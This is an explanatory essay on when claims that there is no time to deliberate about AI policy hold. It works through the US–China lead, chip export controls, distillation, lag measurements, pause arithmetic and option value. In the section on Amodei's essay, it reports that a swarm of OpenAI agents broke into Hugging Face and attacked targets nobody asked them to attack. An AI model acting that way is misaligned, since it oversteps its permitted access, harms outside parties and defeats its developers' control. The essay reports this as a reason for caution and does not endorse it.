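# When claims that there is no time to deliberate about AI are warranted

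## What a closing-window claim asserts

A closing-window claim is the claim that an option will soon disappear, so people must decide before they finish their usual deliberation. Politicians, executives and campaigners make such claims about artificial intelligence (AI) on both sides of the argument over how fast it should develop. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit organisation that publishes on AI risk, quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, also holds that time is short but draws the opposite conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wants developers to slow down while they learn to keep their systems under control.

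### Laboratories, chips and export controls

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few American companies, known in the field as laboratories, build most of them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their main rivals are Chinese, including large technology groups such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and smaller firms such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. This gap, called China's lag or the American lead, is how many months earlier the leader reached the capability its rival has now.

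Training and running these models takes large numbers of specialised chips, whose combined capacity is called compute. American companies design the best chips, and the US government uses export controls (limits on what companies may sell abroad) to keep the most advanced ones out of China. The controls also cover what China needs to make such chips itself. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the US and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Since December 2024, American rules have also barred sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need.

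Chinese companies still get American compute. They buy chips that fall just under the export limits, smuggle some, and above all rent, because the rules on selling a chip to a Chinese company do not stop that company from using the same chip in a Malaysian data centre. They also practise distillation, in which engineers send a stronger model millions of questions, record its answers and reasoning, and train their own model to imitate them. American officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this maliciously and on a large scale. China's commerce ministry calls the charge groundless and says that many AI companies distil, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

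### Five premises

Suppose a senator urges colleagues to ban the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies this month, without hearings, because otherwise China will catch up. This argument has the usual form of a closing-window claim, and it holds only if five things are all true.

1. *Option:* an option exists now. Here the option is to hold Chinese laboratories back by denying them compute. If they already own all the chips they need, there is nothing left to save.
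2. *Deadline:* the option will vanish by roughly a stated time. If Chinese companies will probably depend on rented chips for another three years, the Senate has time for hearings.
3. *Cost:* losing the option is costly, compared with the best option that would remain. If renting speeds Chinese laboratories up by only a few weeks, the loss is small.
4. *Fit:* the proposed action would use the option. If the renters can simply move to data centres whose owners ignore American law, the ban saves nothing.
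5. *No shortcut:* nobody can shorten the deliberation enough to fit the time, or run it alongside the action. If officials could require licences for 90 days while the Senate holds its hearings, senators would not have to choose between acting and thinking.

Refuting any one of the five assertions defeats the case for haste. The ban might still be a good idea, but the senator would have to get it passed on ordinary grounds and at the ordinary speed.

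The whole claim can therefore never be more probable than its least probable premise. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all five together about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power). If the premises tend to be true together, the figure is higher, though never above 80%. A one-in-three chance can still justify haste if the loss would be enormous and the hasty action is easy to undo, so low odds do not refute a closing-window claim. But even a very strong argument for one premise may raise the probability of the whole claim very little.

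The premise that the proposed action fits the problem is the easiest to overlook when the problem is alarming. Suppose China is about to overtake the United States in AI, and that this would be a disaster. Senator Ted Cruz's answer is light regulation, without European-style rules, so that the United States can beat China by innovating faster. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object that this treats deregulation as a necessity when it is one policy among several. They think an American lead is worth having, and say that policymakers may rightly pursue it through chip design, data centres and power generation. Relaxing safety rules may also add little speed. A rough calculation in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of concrete safety demands on the race at perhaps 1 to 2%. If that is roughly right, scrapping those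 demands would do little to keep the United States ahead, however fast the window is closing.

People who fear AI itself can make the same leap, from "this is dangerous and near" to "governments must impose a slowdown now". The risks of a slowdown described in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* include concentrating power, centralising AI development and giving ground unwisely to authoritarian regimes. A short deadline rules out slow remedies but doesn't show which quick remedy to use.

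### What closes the window

In many of these claims, the window closes when a rival takes the lead. That is less final than it sounds, because the lead depends on relative speed and can change hands again. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to take the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that Google was back in the contest about a year and a half after it recognized the threat. Arbel and Tokson go further, arguing that AI competition has no finish line because knowledge leaks to followers. The exception they consider is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If the gains from that grew exponentially, a small early lead might become permanent, but they doubt that the gains will grow that way.

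A rival's speed may also depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the cycling term "drafting" for the progress a follower makes because a leader is ahead, whether by distilling the leader's models or by copying methods the leader has already shown to work. Anyone who calculates a deadline from the follower's current speed assumes that it won't change when the leader's does.

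Even without a rival, a window can close at a technical threshold, when AI systems become capable enough that some safeguard no longer works or can no longer be put in place. The date depends on absolute progress, so developers bring it closer by racing and push it back by pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability improvements without stopping development. Thresholds are hard to locate before someone crosses them, and a laboratory that loses control of a system cannot count on a second chance the way Google could.

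Political opportunities close for more ordinary reasons. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto called the timing of Amodei's essay "impeccable" because a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had brought safety worries into the mainstream, AI systems had been involved in a series of hacks, and China seemed too far behind to benefit from a pause. A summit between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, planned for 24 September, set a deadline. Deadlines like this are easy to check, but they are also the most likely to recur, because there will be other summits. The claim that legislators will lose interest by spring is much less serious than the claim that nobody will be able to control these systems by spring, and a speaker can slide from one to the other without noticing.

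### Anthropic's paper and Amodei's essay

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper of 14 May 2026, is about the risk that China overtakes the United States in AI. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have the talent to compete but lack the compute, and that they stay close only by getting round export controls and distilling American models. It also argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, so very powerful systems may be near, and that whoever leads when they arrive will shape the rules for their use. Anthropic says that if the United States and its allies act now, they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but that the window "will not necessarily remain open for long". It asks for tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign data centres, measures against distillation, and government support for exporting American AI. The paper describes two scenarios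 for 2028. In one, policymakers have done all this and the American lead is 12 to 24 months and growing. In the other, they have not, and Chinese models trail by only a few months.

Amodei's September essay is about a technical threshold, with the rival setting a limit. He gives two reasons to slow down. First, he writes that AI has advanced far faster since roughly the summer because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm, equally out of line with its developers' wishes, could have caused a catastrophe. He therefore proposes pacing in three steps: outside evaluators inside each laboratory, coordination among companies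 in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei as holding that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because slowing further could let Chinese projects pull ahead and put themselves in a position to dominate democracies militarily. So he also asks Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

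| Premise | Anthropic, May 2026 | Amodei, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Option | Argues for it: American compute far exceeds China's | Argues for it: today's models are advanced enough to learn from and not yet at critical levels |
| Deadline | Argues in part: AI is accelerating, but the closing date stays vague | Argues in part: AI is accelerating, and one incident shows where it may lead |
| Cost | Argues at length: repression, military power, weaker safety practice | Argues for the danger of losing control; mostly asserts the danger of a Chinese lead |
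| Fit | Argues for chip controls and curbs on distillation; assumes it for exports | Argues that extra time would help; assumes that the lead can pay for it |
| No shortcut | Assumes it | Presents slowing as a way to gain time for deliberation |

Anthropic's evidence that a 12-to-24-month lead is achievable also weakens its case for a deadline. The company cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produces 4% as much aggregate compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. If Huawei is falling further behind, policymakers are not obviously short of time. To defend the deadline, Anthropic would have to argue that smuggling, renting and distillation cancel the advantage, or that leads will soon compound and an early one will count for more. It makes both points but does not use them to work out when the chance to secure that lead would end.

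The two scenarios also compare acting with never acting, while a case for haste needs a comparison between acting now and acting after, say, six months of hearings. By the time Anthropic published, Congress had already begun on part of the programme through its normal process, with a House committee unanimously approving a bill against distillation. The third request, for exports, serves to win markets and influence abroad, so a closing window on the lead in model capability does not make it urgent.

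Amodei is unusual in arguing that his window has a beginning as well as an end. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He also treats the last premise differently, since he thinks a slowdown, though it must be decided quickly, would give society more time for "the necessary public deliberations". In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien creature who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The comparison gives a reason to think deliberation is slow, but it doesn't show whether governments could speed it up for this one purpose.

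One document calls for a longer lead and the other for slower progress, and these aims are compatible if a country can build up a lead and then use it up by slowing down. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, and the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wanted in May would just about cover that.

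Nobody yet has a lead long enough to allow a year or two of slowing while Chinese laboratories continue at full speed. The current lead may be only about six months. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei's chip measures could widen it over the next three to five years, but he places the danger as little as six to twelve months away. The alternative is for China to slow as well, but Amodei concedes that a broad agreement to limit the rate of development would be much harder to reach, because each side would have so much to gain by breaking it.

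This difficulty assumes that every month the US slows down shortens its lead by a month. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests otherwise, because followers who rely on the leader's progress slow down when the leader does. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is compute, which a slowdown in research would leave intact. If they are right, Amodei's remedy is more compatible with his closing window than his own account suggests.

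The measures that would lengthen the lead may also undermine the third step of his plan, which needs Beijing's consent. The state-run *Global Times* dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Bauschard adds that China's leaders could see an overwhelming American lead as a closing window of their own, which would give them a reason to move against Taiwan or the American AI effort before the lead became durable.

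## Evidence that a rival is catching up

When David Sacks argues that every month counts, he treats three questions about China as one: how far behind it is, whether the gap is shrinking, and whether it would overtake the United States if American companies waited. A closing-window claim requires that China would overtake. A rival that copies everything from the leader can stay two months behind indefinitely and never pass. A rival that is a year behind but improves twice as fast will draw level in a year even if the leader never pauses. So a small gap is weak evidence of a deadline, and a shrinking gap isn't much better, unless there is reason to think the rival could keep improving with nobody ahead to follow.

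### How far behind China is

Researchers measure how far Chinese AI models lag behind American ones by giving both the same tests, known as benchmarks, and finding the age of the American model that the best Chinese model matches. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 months because no Chinese model beat OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024.

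Small differences in score can change the estimated lag a lot. In Epoch AI's data, which run to December 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 145.3 and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 146.8. If scores within a point of each other count as tied, these two are not, and someone counting back from Qwen3-Max in mid-December would get a lag of eight months. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point more, the two would have tied and the lag would have been roughly five months. That half point is small compared with Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max, which is 13 points wide.

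The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests individual Chinese models. Using a method from educational testing, it gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the difference between the two sets the model's chance of solving the task. CAISI (2026) applied this method to 35 models and 16 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, a model eight months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June, matched an American model from December 2025 overall, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks it matched one from February 2026, a lag of four months.

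The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured the gap in hacking skills between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models trail by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it rests on fewer tests, and the simulated networks have no defenders.

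More recently, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) cites an Epoch AI comparison that puts Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Apart from the extremes in Epoch AI's series, all these lags fall between four and eight months.

### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tests matters most when a developer is choosing them for its own model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about two months behind, while CAISI estimated eight. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results and included two that developers could not easily have trained on. One of them, PortBench, tests whether a model can rewrite a software tool in a different programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5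 scored 100%.

This is also why a gap in scores is a poor guide to a gap in time. Once models have nearly solved a test, their scores are close together. War on the Rocks, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the gap between the top American and Chinese models on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes, fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. That doesn't establish that China has nearly caught up, because the figure doesn't show how many months of work 2.7% represents.

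Lags in months have the opposite weakness. They measure how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level, but a policymaker wants to know how long the rival will take to reach the leader's. Suppose an American company releases a model far better than any before it. The score gap jumps that day, but the lag hardly moves, because the American frontier was at its old level just the day before. If Chinese laboratories then take a year to match the new model, the lag will rise towards 12 months, which nobody would have known from its value on release day.

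Release dates can also mislead about whether a rival is catching up. Moonshot, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 seven days after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 writes that Kimi K3's benchmark results would, at face value, suggest that it had caught up, but does not accept that reading. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in joint tests by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

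Comparisons of released models miss the ones that companies keep to themselves. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month gap because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese laboratories seem to release theirs quickly. The two months are the writer's personal estimate, but it is plausible that the gap is larger than released models suggest.

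Finally, many comparisons of open and closed models are used to compare countries. This works tolerably well today because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. It would stop working if an American company released a very strong open model, which would shrink the measured gap without any Chinese progress, or if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models openly. Alibaba has shown signs of moving that way, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

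### Whether the gap is shrinking

The best evidence that the gap is shrinking comes from cyber, where AISI puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also reports that the gap between open and closed models narrowed over two years to between four and eight months, though it uses data from outside the institute.

The gap in general capabilities shows no clear trend. CAISI's fitted lines put the American lead at roughly eight months over the period it covers. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months in an earlier reading and four months in the period since January 2026. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Tom's Hardware reports that it could grow to about nine months, because Washington has tightened the rules on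 renting chips abroad and American companies have made distillation harder. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips.

Reports of these findings often omit their limits. NDTV's story on the AISI study opened by saying that Chinese open models were catching up with America's frontier systems faster than before. It didn't mention that AISI had tested only hacking skills and had said its results did not support conclusions about anything else. AISI also warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026.

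Governments with better access to information than the public have also been surprised. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Chinese and Japanese models approached the American frontier faster than intelligence agencies had expected. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of a safe lead, but it is little evidence that rivals will overtake the leader, since the agencies would be just as surprised if rivals were only copying quickly.

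### Compute and copying

Whether China could pass the United States depends on how much progress it could make on its own. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. The institute then used experiments on distilling DeepSeek's R1 model to estimate that copying recovers about 6.5 months of this lead, or half.

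80,000 Hours compares the same result to giving the rival four times as many chips. The two versions agree if each doubling of the compute ratio adds a fixed number of months to the lead. A ratio of sixteen is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out to 3.25 months per doubling. Copying that shortens the lead by 6.5 months is then equivalent to two doublings, or four times the compute.

The estimate depends heavily on the ratio of 16. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 in which the United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of just over five. By the same rule, that ratio would give a lead of only about eight months. This is close to the lag that Epoch AI observes, so it would leave almost nothing for distillation to explain. The ratio of 16 is probably the better input because it covers the compute that the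 leading laboratories can use, not all the compute in the country. 80,000 Hours says that the United States makes 50 times as much AI computing power as China, but that ratio measures production, and many of the chips Chinese companies use are American.

Several writers give copying less weight than the Institute for Progress does. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, gives a laboratory a good start on reasoning, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress or that cutting it off would slow Chinese laboratories much. Kyle Chan told a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that the stronger model's outputs can interact unpredictably with what the weaker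 model has already learned.

ChinaTalk, however, suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months. For example, specialised training data that American laboratories buy new often sells for far less a few months later. CNAS (2026) adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, other Chinese developers can freely distil from the resulting model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the gap at three to six months and reports an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that it could almost double without distillation.

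Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by repeated attempts at a task, shows most clearly how a rival can catch up. American companies now use more than half their compute on it and related methods, up from 5% in early 2024. A rival can skip much of that trial and error by training on the finished model's answers. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model.

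Copying a stronger model's outputs looks more effective on mathematics with checkable answers than on broader tests, though. In the Epoch AI essay, models of different sizes learn from DeepSeek's R1, and the smaller ones fall much further behind it on a broad science test than on routine mathematics. The smallest scores 84% on the mathematics test against R1's 97%, but only 34% on the science test against R1's 72%. The essay tentatively concludes that copying can cut compute severalfold, but probably not tenfold, and that laboratories still need to do large amounts of reinforcement learning themselves.

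The same essay distinguishes three ways a laboratory with little compute can keep up: inventing better methods than its rivals, reproducing their methods, or training on their models' outputs. Only invention could take it past the frontier, and there is no obvious reason why a laboratory with less compute should invent faster, since testing new methods also takes compute. The essay points out that the modern large language model and the reasoning model both came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute.

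Some Chinese executives share the worry. According to Chinese media cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade his AI division to distil other companies' models, arguing that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass Claude. The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier, who can sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison holds as long as the leading laboratories keep advancing. A laboratory that has copied its way to the frontier has strong models and experienced engineers, so it may be better placed to invent the next method than one that stayed a year behind.

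### What a pause would cost

A simple formula connects drafting with the price of a pause. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and halts for d months, and a share s of the rival's progress depends on drafting. During the halt the rival keeps only the other share of its speed, so it gains d × (1 − s) months and the remaining lead is

L − d(1 − s).

A leader that is seven months ahead and halts for three months keeps a lead of 5.5 months if half of its rival's progress depends on following the leader, and four months if none does. Slowing down reduces the lead proportionally less than halting, so six months at half speed reduce it as much as a three-month halt.

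A rival seven months behind still has seven months of American progress to learn from after the leader stops, but the formula assumes that copying ends immediately. The Institute for Progress estimate shows how much this could matter. If copying always wins back half of the lead compute would give, a three-month halt cuts the compute-only lead from 13 months to 10 and the actual lead from 6.5 to 5. The loss is 1.5 months, as the formula gives for a share of one half. But if copying is worth a fixed 6.5 months however wide the gap is, the actual lead falls to 3.5 months, a loss of all three months. The estimate fits both readings, and nobody seems to have tested which is right.

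They differ less about overtaking. A rival can't copy a model that nobody has built, so even a fixed benefit from copying must disappear as the rival catches up. If American laboratories stopped advancing, Chinese laboratories would have to close the full 13-month gap in compute to pass them, unless models they had already copied helped them build better ones.

The formula also holds the rival's own speed constant. But a pause might prompt Beijing to spend more, or Chinese companies might find more chips to rent. The table shows how much of a seven-month lead would remain after a three-month halt if the independent part of China's progress doubled in speed, and how long a halt could last before China caught up.

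| | No drafting (s = 0) | Half from drafting (s = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Rival keeps its own pace | 4 months left; level after 7 | 5.5 months left; level after 14 |
| Rival doubles its own pace | 1 month left; level after 3.5 | 4 months left; level after 7 |

If a rival doubled its own pace, that would cancel the whole benefit of its dependence on drafting. This is the strongest objection to pausing because of a measured lag, but such a doubling looks difficult within a year or so. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese chips are closing the gap on paper, but that their software is unstable and poorly documented, so developers will probably prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have substantially slowed China, but that they affect a whole industry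 more than any single training run. A government that concentrated its scarce chips on one laboratory might therefore speed up work on its best model even while the industry as a whole stayed short of compute.

The effect of a pause on the lead also depends on its type. ChinaTalk distinguishes restrictions on development, such as limits on compute, from delays in release, in which companies keep building models but test them for longer before publishing them. If drafting is worth about six months and American companies hold their models back for six extra months, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of fresh material, so the gap between the best models on each side might hardly change. Restrictions on compute would shorten the lead. By the rule of 3.25 months per doubling, giving up half of American compute would shorten it by a little over three months, not counting any drafting.

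### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei's limit on any slowdown raises the question of how long the lead should be. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown how far ahead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She infers from the policies on offer that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and thinks this will make "get ahead first" a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

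Her objection is a serious problem for claims that the window is closing. If no lead would ever be enough, measuring the lead can't affect the decision, and a report that China is six months behind supports haste just as much as a report that it is 16 months behind.

The people Qian questions reply that benchmarks may not capture everything and that China may have some advantage that will speed it up later. Qian disputes this. Hidden progress is possible, since nobody outside a laboratory can test an unreleased model, but the hidden progress that outsiders know of is mainly American, because American companies are the ones that hold models back. Qian also finds most of China's supposed secret advantages weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its laboratories lack chips, not power. It has many talented researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers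 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

Uncertainty about hidden progress is best treated as a reason for a safety margin, which advocates can quantify. Suppose someone wants a 12-month halt that ends with the United States still three months ahead. If half of China's progress depends on drafting, the United States needs a nine-month lead at the start, and if none does, it needs 15. Today's seven-month lead would leave the United States one month ahead in the first case and five months behind in the second. Someone who suspects hidden Chinese progress can add months to the margin and defend the larger figure. Qian's complaint is fair when advocates refuse to give a figure.

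### The race as a game with four outcomes

People who say that the United States can't wait often picture the choice as a game between two players, each of whom either races to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as the best humans in every kind of mental work) or holds back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this game, using numbers to rank how good each of the four possible outcomes is for each player.

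| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A does better by racing (4 instead of 3). If B races, A again does better by racing (2 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Any payoffs ranked in the same order give the same result.

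Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum built the table to represent the case for racing, which they reject. The 4 for racing alone depends on the assumptions that winning is safe and that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological superiority to dominate everybody else. They argue that the winner may not come to dominate, and that racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including loss of control over AI systems and a preventive war by a rival afraid of losing.

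Suppose these dangers cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5 and leave the other numbers as they are. A then does better by holding back if B holds back (3 rather than 2.5) and by racing if B races (2 rather than 0). Each player has a reason to race only if it expects the other to, so the decision depends on evidence about the rival's intentions. The paper makes a similar argument in words. It accepts that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but argues that such certainty is implausible and that each side can influence what the other does, through cooperation and perhaps deterrence.

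The prisoner's dilemma table also leaves out time, which is what a closing-window claim is about. It gives a player who holds back alone the worst result, a 0, whether the pause lasts a week or forever. But a leader with a seven-month lead who halts for three months will still be ahead unless its rival speeds up enormously. The 0 fits only a pause long enough for the rival to overtake, and how long that is depends on the size of the lead and how fast the rival advances on its own. Someone who cites the prisoner's dilemma as a reason to hurry is therefore assuming that the rival would overtake during the pause.

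### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can check the abilities of Chinese models quite well when the weights are public. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, ran them on its own servers, and reproduced some of the developers' published results to check its setup. Independent researchers with enough compute can do the same and could contradict CAISI, which matters because its parent agency, NIST, lists assessing the state of international AI competition among its tasks. Outsiders can test closed Chinese models only through the developer's own service, and they can't test unreleased models from either country, so they can only partly see how the two countries' best models compare.

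Compute is harder to check. Epoch AI labels its estimate of the compute used to train DeepSeek's R1 "confident", but its figures for Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 "speculative". Training runs also account for only part of a laboratory's compute, and Epoch AI acknowledges in its essay that there is too little data on laboratories' overall compute budgets. Trade statistics help a little. When Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. But these statistics miss chips that are smuggled or rented.

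The share of Chinese progress that depends on drafting is the most important unknown in the formula, and it may soon become easier to estimate. Anthropic says its new defences, which include hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on distillation, their progress should slow over the coming months.

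Unfortunately, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the defences, because Washington tightened the rules on rented chips at about the same time and either change could cause a slowdown. The defences are also incomplete. When a developer uses Claude to write software, its reasoning is hidden but its actions remain visible, and Chinese laboratories can train on those actions. ChinaTalk thinks these laboratories have relied most on American models, and come closest to the American frontier, in coding. Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around its measures. The figures on both defences come from the companies that built them.

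Intentions are even harder to verify, because public behaviour can be staged. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told TIME that China has an incentive to appear willing to block imports of American chips, partly to make Washington think that China doesn't need them. Reports also differ on why Zhang banned distillation. The Information reported that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House, while other reports stressed his fear of staying second.

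Tools for tracking a rival's progress may improve. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends government research on verification, a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify, and ways for intelligence agencies to monitor compute without the other side's consent. Such monitoring could show how many chips a rival was running, but not how far the rival would get with them if American labs stopped advancing the frontier.

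## What is lost by waiting and whether it can be recovered

Measuring a rival's progress helps to estimate when a window for action will close. Whether to act before then depends on what people lose if it closes, what they lose if they act in haste and turn out to be wrong, and which of these losses they could later recover. A government that mistakenly bans chip rentals can lift the ban, though it can't restore the business that data centres lost. Nobody can take back an AI system that has escaped its developers' control. Economists worked out much of this reasoning in the 1970s while studying building projects that irreversibly destroyed natural land.

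### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) identified a flaw in the common practice of replacing each uncertain quantity in a cost-benefit analysis with its average. When projects are irreversible and their effects will become clearer with time, this method leads analysts to approve them too often, because it leaves out option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

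*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) gives the simplest version. A landowner can develop or preserve a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the owner will know by the start of the second period whether it pays. Suppose developing now earns 10 in the first period and has equal chances of earning 100 or losing 60 in the second. The second period then averages 20, so developing now is worth 30. An analyst who works with averages recommends developing, because waiting gives up the first period's 10 and is worth only 20. But an owner who waits will develop only if the news is good, so waiting is worth half of 100, or 50. The option value is the difference between 50 and 20.

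Waiting has option value only because it can prevent mistakes. Here that value is 30, the loss of 60 that the owner might avoid by waiting multiplied by its one-in-two chance. Raising the possible gain from 100 to 200 would not change the option value, because an owner who develops now could collect that gain too.

Option value doesn't always make waiting the better choice. If developing now earned 40 in the first period, it would be worth 60 in total, and the owner should develop. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress this, citing Arrow and Fisher's own remark that an irreversible act may still be worth doing. Irreversibility lowers the net benefit of acting, and people then weigh what remains against the costs as usual.

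The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more as the conditions for option value. Fisher points out that learning and the freedom to postpone are useful only together, because new information can't help someone who is already committed and postponing can't help someone who will learn nothing. A legislature therefore gains no option value from three months of hearings that could not change any votes. Anyone who asks for more time to consider an AI policy should be able to say what they expect to learn.

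### When waiting is the irreversible choice

The argument for waiting assumes that whoever waits can still act later. Where that is false, the same reasoning favours acting. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, notes that environmental policy involves two irreversibilities. Money spent on cleaner equipment can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait, but some pollution stays in the air permanently or nearly so, which is a reason to act.

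In his example, a policy that would end emissions of a pollutant costs $2 billion, which nobody can recover. Each ton of the pollutant does $20 of harm a year now, and in ten years it will do either $10 or $30, with equal chances. The pollutant disperses at 2% a year. The policy's average benefits are $2.5 billion, so it passes the usual test of benefits exceeding costs. But waiting ten years, and then adopting the policy only if the harm is $30, is better than adopting it now by about $87 million. With everything else the same, if the pollutant disperses at only 1% a year, the damage is harder to undo and acting now is better by $162 million.

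Pindyck then widens the uncertainty, so that the harm will turn out to be either nothing or $40 a ton. Waiting is now better by $506 million, and by $341 million even when the pollutant disperses slowly. Someone who expects to learn a great deal can therefore justify waiting even while lasting damage accumulates.

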